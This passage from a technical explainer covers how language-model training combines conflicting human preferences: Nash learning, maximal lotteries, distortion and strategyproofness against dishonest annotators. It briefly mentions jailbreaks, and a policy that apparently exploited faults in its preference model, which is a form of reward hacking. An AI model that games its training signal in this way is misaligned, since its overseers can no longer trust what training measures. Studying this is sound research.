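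Response times may provide similar information without further questions. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a boundary, and then chooses. A larger gap in reward makes the evidence build up faster. If all the students had the same boundary, those with a gap of −7 would decide about two and a half times as fast as those with a gap of 2.19. If their gap were −20 instead of −7, they would decide almost three times as fast as they did at −7. Response times can therefore distinguish between strong preferences that lead to nearly the same choices.

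*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives a method that recovers the population's average preference from anonymous choices and response times, even when the common boundary is unknown. Standard datasets for language models do not yet include response times, though they would be easy to record. It would be harder to isolate the time spent deciding, since an annotator may spend a minute reading two long answers and a second choosing between them, and may also be interrupted. The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which is doubtful because some people are more cautious than others.

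### Using information about who answered

A developer who knows which type of person made each comparison can learn the average reward. Shirali and colleagues suppose that one person of each type judges every pair, and that the types are equally common. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that a person with gap g chooses the first answer are exp(g). Multiplying these odds across people gives the probability that everyone chooses the first answer divided by the probability that everyone chooses the second. This ratio equals the exponential of the sum of the gaps. For example, two types with gaps of 2 and −1 tend to prefer different answers, but both choose the first 23.7 per cent of the time and both choose the second 8.7 per cent of the time. The ratio is 2.7, or exp(1), and the gaps add up to 1. The developer can therefore calculate the sum of the gaps from the cases where everyone agrees, and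 divide it by the number of types to get the average.

The method has to discard every case of disagreement, which is 68 per cent of the data in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, the same is true of any loss that trains the policy directly and is guaranteed to find the best policy given enough data. A developer can use all the data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores, but must then pay to train and store several models.

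They tested the agreement method on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on anonymous labels ranked test pairs in the order of the true average reward 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.9 per cent for the agreement method. For direct preference optimization, the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 per cent. To build the training data, they sampled the three types' choices for each pair repeatedly until the choices matched, so the results leave out the loss of data that a real developer would face.

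Developers often do not know which types matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose looking for disagreement in anonymous data by training the reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of just one. On the Anthropic dataset, the range was wide where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Preferring answers with reliably good scores also made the model less likely to favour harmful answers obtained through jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Developers can use a wide range to see where to ask more questions, but it does not show who disagrees or how much they have at stake.

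### Giving each view its share

All these methods aim at one ranking. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to match how often each answer is given to the share of people who rank it first. Comparisons do not fully determine those shares, but they limit them. If only 40 per cent of people prefer the curry to the stew, at most 40 per cent can have the curry as their favourite. An answer's upper limit is therefore its lowest share of wins against any other answer. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability in proportion to its limit.

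For the three dishes, the limits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. They add up to 1, so the policy suggests the stew 60 per cent of the time and the curry 40 per cent, matching people's first choices. When the limits add up to more than 1, the match is less exact; if they add up to 2, for example, each answer is guaranteed only half of its proper share. Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can both guarantee every group some share and always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, so they include a setting that shifts the method gradually from one goal to the other.

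One test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to compare the methods on two measures. The first was how often people preferred a method's choice to a random film. The second was the fraction of its proper share that a film received, taken for the film where this fraction was smallest. Standard reward learning scored 78 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second, because it always chose the same film. The proportional method scored 60 and 49 per cent. The trade-off was similar when a small language model was trained on questions about favourite colours, but the proportional method scored only 9 per cent on the second measure. On more realistic prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying the preferences, the proportional method and direct preference optimization differed much less.

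Proportionality counts only first choices, so the curry gets no credit for being every meat eater's second choice. A vegetarian also has a 60 per cent chance of being told to cook beef. If vegetarians mind this much more than meat eaters mind the curry, always suggesting the curry would give a higher average reward. Halpern and colleagues describe alternatives that keep several reward models and either show the user more than one answer or choose the model that fits the user's stated preferences. For example, a chatbot could ask whether the user eats meat. But these alternatives don't help when one policy has to apply to everyone, such as a rule about which dangerous questions the chatbot will refuse to answer.

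## Choosing a policy as the equilibrium of a game

Standard preference learning orders answers by giving each one a reward, but the preferences of a majority may have no consistent order. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators rank the three dinner suggestions in the order stew (A), curry (B), lentils (C). Another 35 per cent are vegetarians and rank them B, C, A. The remaining 25 per cent avoid spicy food and rank them C, A, B. The majority margin between two answers is the share of annotators who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second.

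| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 65% | 0.30 |
| **B over C** | 75% | 0.50 |
| **C over A** | 60% | 0.20 |

Each annotator has a consistent ranking, yet the majority preferences form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. It arises because a different group of annotators makes up each majority.

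If the chatbot always suggests the same dish, there is another that most people prefer. Bradley–Terry ranks the dishes by Borda score and so picks B, although 65 per cent prefer A to B. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the winner can also depend on which pairs the developer leaves out. A gets the highest fitted reward if nobody compares A with C, B does if nobody compares A with B, and C does if nobody compares B with C.

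A developer can instead train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. With enough data, the model returns 65 per cent for A against B regardless of how often that pair appears. It can also represent the whole circle of preferences, but it does not determine which answer the chatbot should give.

### A lottery that no answer beats

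One solution is to choose a dish at random, with probabilities derived from a two-player game. Each player picks a dish, and a player's payoff is the majority margin of their dish over the other player's. A maximal lottery is a random choice whose expected margin is at least zero against any choice by the other player. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such lottery exists. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea of maximal lotteries to Kreweras and its systematic development to Fishburn.

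For the three dishes, the lottery gives A with probability 0.5, B with 0.2 and C with 0.3. The table shows how much each dish contributes to the lottery's expected margin against an opponent who always picks one particular dish.

| Opponent's dish | From A | From B | From C | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| **C** | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

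No single dish beats the lottery. An opponent who also randomises gets a weighted average of the single dishes' results, which is again zero. In this example, each dish's probability equals the margin between the other two. B, the Borda winner, gets the smallest probability because the margin between A and C is the smallest. If the lottery picked B much more often, an opponent could beat it by always picking A.

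These probabilities also differ from the shares of people who rank each dish first, which are 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The proportional method of Kim and colleagues would match those shares here, but an opponent who always picked A would beat that mixture about 53 per cent of the time.

The maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, so for the earlier population of meat eaters and vegetarians it would pick the stew every time. Adding exact copies of an answer does not change the other answers' chances of being picked, but according to Halpern and colleagues, adding near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

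### Adding the reference policy

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to whole policies. The preference model stands in for the person who compares their answers. With the usual KL penalty, the payoff of policy π against policy π′ is

P(π over π′) − β × KL(π, π_ref) + β × KL(π′, π_ref).

The last term raises a player's payoff when the opponent departs from the reference policy. With this term, the two players' payoffs always add up to 1, so a player can gain only at the other's expense.

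Without a KL penalty, there can be several equilibria. For example, if people are indifferent between two answers that beat all the others, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. Adding the penalty makes the equilibrium unique. Suppose two different policies, π₁ and π₂, were both equilibria. Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in a game where payoffs add up to a constant, so both policies would be best responses to π₁. But P(π over π₁) is linear in π and the KL penalty is strictly convex, so a half-and-half mixture of the two would do better against π₁ than either, which is a contradiction.

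The equilibrium has a familiar form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(P(y over π*) / β) / Z.

This is the standard training formula with the reward replaced by the probability of beating the equilibrium policy. Since π* appears on both sides, a computer has to solve for it step by step. The results below assume the reference policy gives each dish a third of the time.

| Penalty weight β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
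| **1** | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| **0.1** | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| **0.01** | 51% | 21% | 28% |
| **No penalty** | 50% | 20% | 30% |

At β = 1, B is still barely ahead of A. A heavy penalty keeps the opponent close to the reference policy, so answers gain probability according to how well they do against a typical reference answer, which is a Borda score. The two approaches therefore differ most when the penalty is light.

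The game's equilibrium and the policy with the highest average reward can differ even when everybody's choices fit Bradley–Terry. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three answers have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy must give the first answer twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two in that ratio gives an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. But people prefer the third answer to the mixture 50.5 per cent of the time. A KL penalty can restrict the policy in a similar way. The equilibrium depends on how often people prefer an answer, while the average reward also depends on how strongly they prefer it, so a developer who trusts the fitted rewards as a measure of strength has a reason to choose the mixture.

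### Nash-MD

Self-play, in which a policy repeatedly improves against itself, is the obvious way to find the equilibrium, but it may cycle. If A beats B, C beats A and B beats C, a policy that mostly suggests B learns to suggest A, then C, and then B again. Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' algorithm, steadies the process by pulling the opponent towards the reference policy. Each round has three steps, where s is the step size.

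1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy. The blend gives each answer a probability proportional to π(y)^(1 − sβ) × π_ref(y)^(sβ).
2. For each answer, find the probability that people prefer it to an answer drawn from the blend.
3. Multiply the answer's probability under the blend by exp(s × that preference probability), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

With β = 0.1, the policy starts by choosing each dish a third of the time and is updated using the step sizes from the paper's theorem, which shrink over time. After one round, it chooses A, B and C 37, 44 and 19 per cent of the time. B gains most because it has the highest Borda score. In the second round, A gains because the policy now chooses B more often, and the split becomes 41, 40 and 19 per cent. Further rounds bring the policy towards the equilibrium of 44, 32 and 24 per cent.

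With these step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy after T rounds is at most

8 / (β²(T + 1)).

The guarantee applies to the final policy, so a developer does not have to store earlier ones. But it becomes weak when β is small. Munos and colleagues used β = 0.008 and 10,000 training steps in their experiment. With these values, the formula bounds the divergence at 12.5, which is far too large to be informative.

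The version for language models also departs from the theorem. At each step, the current policy writes one answer and the blend writes another. The algorithm then makes the first answer more likely if its chance of being preferred, adjusted for the KL penalty, exceeds one half, and less likely if it falls below. It blends the policies one word fragment at a time, so the opponent differs slightly from a blend of whole answers. The developer sets the share of the reference policy separately.

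### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested this version on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with about 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. At best, the preference model agreed with people on about 78 per cent of test pairs and the reward model on about 76 per cent. They then trained policies with each model. To compare any two policies, they had PaLM 2, a much larger language model, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries.

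| Opponent in training | Win rate against standard RLHF |
|---|---|
| **The current policy (self-play)** | 48.9% |
| **Blend with 12.5% reference** | 59.8% |
| **Blend with 25% reference** | 51.9% |
| **Blend with 37.5% reference** | 56.1% |
| **Blend with 50% reference** | 50.1% |
| **Blend with 75% reference** | 28.4% |
| **The reference policy alone** | 14.8% |

Training only against the reference policy produced a model that beat the reference 94 per cent of the time but lost badly to everything else. The researchers suspect that it exploited faults in the preference model, which can be over-optimised just as a reward model can.

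The best blend did well, but the researchers selected its 59.8 per cent win rate from several settings after the fact, and they say that the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is superior. As the reference share increases, the win rate falls, rises and falls again. These changes are larger than the sampling error of about 2.3 points, which suggests that chance differences between training runs also affected the results. The experiment also provides little evidence about cycles, because the policy trained against the 12.5 per cent blend beat every other policy in the tournament, so there was no need for a lottery among them.

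### Which policy converges

Some algorithms for such games guarantee that the final policy approaches the equilibrium, which is called last-iterate convergence. Others guarantee only average convergence, where the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium but the current policy may keep circling it. For a language model, using the average means storing many versions of the model and picking one at random for each answer, or training another model to imitate the mixture.

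| Method | How it chooses an opponent | What approaches the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious play** | An even mixture of all past policies | The average |
| **Online mirror descent** | The current policy | The average, in general |
| **MTPO** | The current policy, with a KL penalty | The final policy |
| **Nash-MD** | A blend of the current and reference policies | The final policy |
| **EGPO** | The policy after a trial step | The final policy |

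MTPO is a method for conversations with several turns. Munos and colleagues point out that its guaranteed convergence speed depends on the smallest non-zero probability in the reference policy. A language model can give a long answer such a small probability that this guarantee is of no practical use. The Nash-MD bound avoids this dependence. EGPO is an extragradient method. It takes a trial step, finds which direction would have been better from there, and then takes the real step in that direction from the starting point. This counteracts the tendency to circle around the equilibrium. Pásztor and colleagues list about ten such algorithms published since Nash-MD and single out EGPO's last-iterate guarantee as strong.

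These guarantees apply to policies whose answer probabilities can each be set freely. Updating a neural network changes the probabilities of many answers at once, so last-iterate convergence in theory is a reason to try a method, but it does not ensure that the final model is near the equilibrium.

### Letting one policy respond to the other

In the games so far, both policies choose at the same time. Pásztor and colleagues have them move in turn, as in a Stackelberg game, which economists use to study a firm that commits before its rival does. The Leader gives an answer, then the Follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer.

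If the Leader suggests A, the Follower replies with C, and only 40 per cent of people prefer the Leader's dish. That share would fall to 35 per cent if the Leader suggested B, and to 25 per cent if it suggested C. Without a KL penalty, the Leader therefore always suggests A. It has no reason to randomise, because the Follower sees which dish it chose. The same comparisons thus lead to B under Borda, a lottery under simultaneous play, and A under the Stackelberg rule.

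The Follower is useful when a person can reject an answer and ask for another. Starting from A, it suggests C and then B. In the example population, 65 per cent of people see their favourite within two suggestions and everybody does within three. With independent draws from the maximal lottery, 55 per cent see it within two and 69 per cent within three. Part of the Follower's advantage arises because the lottery can repeat a dish, whereas any method that avoided repeats would also cover all three dishes in three attempts. Avoiding repeats is harder when a model can reword the same suggestion endlessly.

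Pásztor and colleagues trained one small language model, with half a billion parameters, to play both roles, using a preference model fitted to human annotations. The Leader's answers tied with those of a Nash-MD model, scoring 50.3 per cent. The Follower's answers scored 59.4 per cent against Nash-MD and 60.5 per cent against the Leader answers it had been asked to improve, but using the Follower requires generating a second answer. A preference model produced all these scores, so they do not show that people would agree.

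In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the Follower scored 44.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that approximates human comparisons, and the Leader scored 35.0 per cent. But on a test of following checkable instructions, the Follower scored 61.9 per cent and the Leader 71.7 per cent. Apparently, a judge can prefer a revision even when it follows the user's instructions less well. The training algorithm has only an average-convergence guarantee.

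### Separating the circle from the ranking

A developer may want to know how much of a set of preferences fits on a reward scale before giving up on rewards. One way is to write

log-odds of choosing y over z = r(y) − r(z) + c(y, z),

where c is a cyclic term. In the example, the log-odds are 0.62 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. Differences in reward must add up to zero around the circle, but these numbers add up to 2.12. Spreading that total evenly gives a cyclic term of 0.71 for each pair. The remaining rewards put B ahead of A by 0.09 and A ahead of C by 0.30, so the cyclic term is larger than any difference in reward.

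To score new answers, a model can also learn two further numbers, u and v, for each answer and set

c(y, z) = u(y)v(z) − v(y)u(z).

If we plot each answer at coordinates (u, v), three answers spaced evenly around a circle each beat the next by the same amount. If all the coordinates are zero, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The full model can measure the size of a cycle, but a developer who used it would still need a rule, such as the maximal lottery, to choose a policy. A developer who optimised only r would again choose B.

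The maximal lottery ties with A on average, but it wins only 25 per cent of the time among the annotators who rank A first. Another way to modify the game is to make it risk-sensitive, so that a policy's payoff also falls when its win rate varies between groups. This could protect a group that the average neglects, but the developer would need to know who belongs to which group. The payoffs would also no longer add up to a constant, so the equilibrium policy could be beaten on average.

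In the extreme case, where each policy is judged only by its win rate in the group that likes it least, this approach no longer distinguishes between answers. If both policies always suggest A, neither can gain by switching, because any change displeases the first group. The same is true for B and C, so it is an equilibrium for both policies to always suggest the same dish, whichever dish that is.

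### How much welfare a method can lose

A policy can win comparisons without serving people well. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by welfare, the average reward people receive. It assumes that each user has a reward between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses according to Bradley–Terry with sharpness η. Rewards differ between users, but η is the same for all of them. The developer sees unlimited anonymous comparisons. A method's distortion is the largest ratio, over all possible populations, of the best achievable welfare to the welfare the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 might achieve only half of the welfare that was possible.

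Some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. When η = 4.6, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99 per cent of the time. Suppose 2.3 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses against it about 51 per cent of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair splits 50–50. The special answer has 2.3 times the welfare of any other, but a developer with one comparison from each user can only guess which answer it is, and with many answers the guess is almost always wrong.

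The cause is the flattening of the logistic curve. The minority's difference in reward is 100 times the majority's, but it shifts the choice probability only about 43 times as far. In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. If each user makes several comparisons, a method might find the special answer from the way one person's choices go together. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any method that gives an answer which loses to every other by majority no more than an even share of the probability. That includes both Borda and maximal lotteries.

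Nash learning achieves exactly this limit. The proof encloses the logistic curve between straight lines. For any policies x and y with welfare W(x) and W(y),

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ η × (W(x)/4 − ℓ × W(y)), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest welfare. If x is the equilibrium policy and y is the highest-welfare policy, the left side is therefore at least zero, so the welfare of y is at most D = 1/(4ℓ) times the welfare of x.

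A Borda winner is guaranteed to do well only against the average of the comparison pool. The proof for Borda must therefore compare the winner with the pool and then the pool with the best answer, so the factor D appears twice.

| Method | Without a KL constraint | With a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash learning** | D | D |
| **RLHF and DPO** | At least about η when η is large; at most D² | Can grow exponentially with η |

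At η = 4.6, D is 2.34 and D² is 5.5. The table assumes that the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently from one pool. Without that assumption, the bound for Nash learning still holds, but the distortion of RLHF can be unlimited at any given η.

The exponential loss arises when the comparison pool differs greatly from the reference policy. Suppose, again with η = 4.6, that 96 per cent of users value answer Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 4 per cent value only Y, at 1. The reference policy almost never gives Z, and the KL constraint prevents training from changing that, so the choice is between X and Y. X has about five times the welfare of Y, and 70 per cent of people would choose it over Y. But if Z makes up 99 per cent of the comparison pool, the fitted rewards of X and Y depend mainly on how each does against Z. Y wins 4.9 per cent of those comparisons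 and X wins 4.6 per cent, so RLHF gives Y the higher reward and moves the policy towards it. At η = 10, a similar example can produce a 500-fold loss, while D is about 5.

### What the worst case leaves out

These bounds favour Nash learning, but they do not show that it gives higher welfare in a typical population, and it can give lower welfare in a particular one. Suppose each dinner group values its favourite dish at 1, its second choice at 0.9 and its last at 0, and people choose without errors. Always suggesting B then gives a welfare of 0.71, while the maximal lottery gives 0.62.

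A ratio can also make a small loss look serious. In the population where every pair split 50–50, missing the special answer lowers welfare by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio would also change if a developer measured welfare from a different zero point, even though people's choices would stay the same.

The exponential result for RLHF matters only if developers compare answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Many developers draw the answers from the reference policy itself, and in that case Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is under a KL constraint. Their analysis also treats each prompt separately and assumes that training finds the exact equilibrium. With limited data, the error in their bounds grows as the rarest answer becomes rarer, which is a severe problem for a model with an enormous range of possible answers.

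The results also apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena fits a single Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different tasks and tastes, so Gölz and colleagues warn that its top-ranked chatbot may be much less useful on average than another on the list. The site also tests new and highly ranked chatbots more often, which adds to the concern because the ranking can depend on which pairs people see. Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how far the actual ranking is from one based on welfare.

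### Is the equilibrium worth having?

Pásztor and colleagues object that a lottery is unsuitable where people need consistent answers. In the dinner example, the lottery picks lentils 30 per cent of the time, although three quarters of people prefer the curry to them. This hardly matters for dinner, and language models usually generate text partly at random anyway, but it does matter for a rule about dangerous requests. If a model refused 70 per cent of the time, someone who asked three times would have about a 66 per cent chance of getting an answer. A developer would do better to settle such a rule separately than to let a lottery decide each request.

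Nash learning also takes more computation. A reward model can grade eight answers to one prompt in eight evaluations, while a preference model needs 28 to compare every pair. Nash-MD has to run the reference policy alongside the current one to produce the opponent's answer. Developers can reduce the number of comparisons by sampling opponents, but this makes the training signal noisier.

How to treat minorities is a more basic difficulty. Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of preferences better than a single reward does. In their example, the combined preferences of three nearly equal groups form a cycle, and the equilibrium policy gives each answer about a third of the time. A slight change in the groups' sizes changes the equilibrium slightly but can make a reward-based policy choose a different answer.

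With only two answers and no KL penalty, however, the equilibrium always gives the majority's preferred answer, so the minority's preference has no effect, just as under the Copeland rule. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot would never mention the grant. The distortion bound limits how bad the average can become, but it does not protect any particular group. The equilibrium gives varied answers when majorities contradict one another, but this variety may not serve any minority well.

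A developer's gain from the lottery therefore depends partly on how often cycles occur. If a large population ranked three answers at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle about 9 per cent of the time, and the chance of having no overall winner would rise with more answers. But real preferences are not random. If answers differ only in length, and everyone prefers answers closer to their own ideal length, the median person's favourite beats every other answer, so there is no cycle at the top. Cycles become possible when answers differ in several ways and groups care about different ones, as with meat and spice.

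Xing found cyclic structure in Chatbot Arena votes, but those votes compare chatbots across many prompts. A developer needs to know how often majorities form a cycle over answers to the same prompt. Measuring this requires many people to judge every pair in a small set of answers, which ordinary training data do not provide. Without cycles, the maximal lottery picks the Condorcet winner, so the choice between Nash learning and a single reward becomes the older dispute between majority rule and Borda.

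## Limiting what a teacher gains by misreporting

The methods for combining preferences in the last two sections assume that people answer honestly. But an annotator who knows how the developer will combine the answers can sometimes get a result she likes better by answering dishonestly.

### How a false answer pays

In the population of 60 per cent meat eaters and 40 per cent vegetarians, the meat eaters prefer the stew (A) to the curry (B) and the curry to the lentils (C). The vegetarians rank the curry first, then the lentils, then the stew. A single fitted reward ranks the dishes by their Borda scores, so the chatbot suggests the curry. Now suppose the meat eaters claim to prefer the lentils to the curry.

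| | Borda score, honest answers | Borda score, meat eaters report A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| **A (stew)** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **B (curry)** | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **C (lentils)** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The stew now wins, although nobody has changed their answers about it. It would have won even if only just over a third of the meat eaters had misreported. If all of them misreport, they risk the vegetarians responding by ranking the lentils first. The lentils then win with a score of 0.7, and everybody gets a dish they like less than the curry.

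Nash learning can also reward false answers. In the cyclic population, the maximal lottery picks A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose the 40 per cent who rank the dishes A, B, C value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their last at 0. If everyone answers truthfully, their expected value from the lottery is 0.68. If they all claim to prefer B to A, B wins a majority against each of the other dishes, so the lottery always picks B and they get 0.9.

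If the other groups value their choices in the same way, this lie also raises welfare, because always suggesting B gives people more value on average than the lottery does. So misreporting doesn't always hurt other people, but it makes the data a less accurate record of what people want.

### Strategic, careless and malicious answers

A strategic annotator misreports only when she gains by it, so a developer can change her behaviour by changing the rule. A careless annotator makes mistakes unintentionally, and a malicious one tries to damage the model under any rule. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) contrast their work in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with research on adversarial corruption, which assumes that an attacker has altered a certain fraction of the data.

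There is little evidence that real annotators or public voters misreport to steer a model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that annotators may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that some might try to amplify particular biases, but neither documents a case. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who lied in screening questions to get better-paid tasks, and weather forecasters who exaggerated the chance of rain to gain influence. Neither group was trying to change how a model behaves.

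Paid annotators probably have little reason either to steer a model or to teach it. The incentive to steer is stronger when a few people set the rules for a system they will use themselves, or when many users coordinate their ratings. On public leaderboards, the companies that enter models have a clearer motive to manipulate the rankings than the voters do. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies how an entrant can raise a model's rank under Borda scoring by choosing which models to nominate, which works even if every voter is honest.

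Strategic answers are also hard to detect. A meat eater who always claims to prefer lentils to curry passes every consistency test, and her answers look like those of an honest person who dislikes curry.

### What strategyproof means

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, each of k annotators judges n pairs that the developer has fixed in advance. Each answer has d known features, such as brevity, and an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of them. Only she knows her weights. If she is honest, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with her true weights. If she is strategic, she picks false weights and answers as if they were hers. She cares only about the true reward she gets from the trained policy, while the developer wants the highest welfare for the annotators as a group.

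A method is strategyproof if, for every annotator, whatever answers the others give and whatever false weights she considers,

her expected reward if she is honest ≥ her expected reward if she misreports.

Strategyproofness is stronger than honesty being a Nash equilibrium, because it requires honesty to be a best response even when others lie. A method is ε-strategyproof if an annotator can never gain more than ε by misreporting.

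The annotator in this model chooses how she will answer in general, and cannot reverse individual answers after giving them. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose this definition because reversing an accidental answer would be error correction rather than manipulation.

### How one annotator can ruin the result

Suppose Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer X scores 0.5 on both features, and answer Y scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The developer estimates each person's weights and picks the answer with the higher total reward. Ana then claims to dislike warmth, with a weight of −1.

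| | Ana's true reward | Ben's reward | True total | Total after Ana's false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer X** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Answer Y** | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ana's lie changes the choice from X to Y and raises her reward from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off person. If Ben gives each feature a weight of 0.5 and both people report honestly, the method picks X, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. Ana's false report makes X appear worth nothing to her, so the method picks Y instead.

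A single annotator can do much more damage. Suppose ten annotators care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about warmth, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares whether answers rhyme. The first answer has an accuracy of almost 1 and no warmth or rhyme. The second has no accuracy, a warmth of 0.01 and a rhyme score slightly above the first answer's accuracy. True total welfare is about 1 for the first answer and 0.01 for the second. If the eleventh annotator claims to care only about rhyme, with a weight of 1, the second answer appears slightly better and wins. She gains 0.01, and welfare falls by a factor of about 100. The factor would be larger if the second answer had less warmth.

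This example depends on the honest annotators having weak preferences. The model caps each person's weights, and the eleventh annotator reports the largest weight allowed while the others report a tenth of it. If the others had weights of 1, the accurate answer would have a total of about 10, and she could not overturn it alone. The ten honest annotators choose the accurate answer 52 per cent of the time, while she chooses the other answer 73 per cent of the time. A developer who fits each person's rewards separately and adds them up therefore gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, and a strategic annotator can answer as consistently as she likes.

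### The price of ruling out every lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a strategyproof method with k annotators can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare, even with unlimited data. For deterministic methods, the proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners is strategyproof only if it has a dictator, a voter whose favourite always wins.

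The proof applies the theorem by turning an election into a preference-learning problem, where each candidate is an answer with its own feature. A voter's reward is 1 for her favourite, slightly less than 1 for her second choice and almost 0 for the rest. A strategyproof learning method then gives a strategyproof voting rule, so the method must either follow a dictator or never choose more than two of the answers.

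Suppose the method follows a dictator whose second choice is everyone else's favourite, and everyone else ranks her favourite last. It picks her favourite, which has a total reward of about 1, although her second choice has a total of about k. The method does even worse if it is limited to two answers that everyone values at almost nothing.

The standard theorem does not cover policies that choose at random. For these, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a theorem by Gibbard on voting with lotteries. In their version, a strategyproof rule must be a random mixture of dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed candidates. The usual version is broader because it replaces dictatorships with any rule that depends on only one voter's ranking.

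The difference affects the proof. For example, a rule could pick a voter at random and toss a coin between her top two choices. In the population the proof uses for this step, the voters have different favourites but share a second choice, so the rule picks that shared choice half the time and achieves about half of the best welfare, much more than 1/k. The proof can handle such rules if each voter instead has several private favourites worth nearly 1 and ranks the shared choice after them, so that such a rule seldom picks it.

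The proof has another gap that is harder to close. Gibbard's theorem applies to voting rules that voters cannot manipulate, however strong or weak their preferences are. The rule in the proof is only known to resist manipulation by voters with the particular rewards the proof gives them. The 1/k limit is therefore well supported for deterministic policies, but the proof does not establish it for random policies that depend on how strongly people feel.

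### Following one annotator at random

In a simple strategyproof method, the developer picks one annotator at random and trains the policy that is best for her. An annotator's report matters only if she is picked, and reporting honestly then gets her the best possible result. The method reaches 1/k if nobody's rewards are negative and the developer knows everyone's preferences.

Each annotator has a 1/k chance of being the one picked. Ignoring whatever the policy gives the other annotators, which is at least zero,

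expected total reward ≥ (1/k) × the sum of what each annotator gets from her own favourite policy.

Each person gets at least as much reward from her own favourite policy as from the welfare-maximising one, so the sum of everyone's rewards from their own favourites is at least the total reward of the welfare-maximising policy. The method therefore achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare. The argument fails if rewards can be negative, because one person's favourite policy could then harm everybody else.

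The worst case requires an unusual pattern of preferences. Suppose ten friends each have a different favourite restaurant, worth 1 to that person and 0 to the others, and all of them value an eleventh restaurant at 0.99. Following a random friend gives an average reward of 0.1, while the eleventh restaurant gives 0.99. In the dinner example with 60 per cent meat eaters, suppose people value their first, second and last choices at 1, 0.9 and 0. The method then gives an average reward of 0.74, and always suggesting the curry gives 0.94, so the method reaches 78 per cent of the best possible reward however many annotators there are.

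Kim and colleagues use this method as a benchmark for a different safeguard, which limits how much a group can gain from manipulation without requiring individuals to be honest. Their condition caps the probability that a group can get its favourite answer by misreporting. The cap rises with the group's share of the population and stays below 100 per cent unless the group is everyone. Borda and maximal lotteries break any such cap, because when there are only two answers, a bare majority always gets its favourite. Following a random annotator meets the strictest version of the condition, in which a group with 60 per cent of the population gets its favourite at most 60 per cent of the time.

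A developer who has only pooled comparisons cannot follow a randomly chosen annotator. If half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if the population is split evenly between B, A, C and C, A, B, but the favourites are then B and C instead of A and C. A developer can tell these populations apart by recording who made each comparison. Kim and colleagues' proportional method needs only pooled comparisons and meets a cap of this kind.

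### Taking the median

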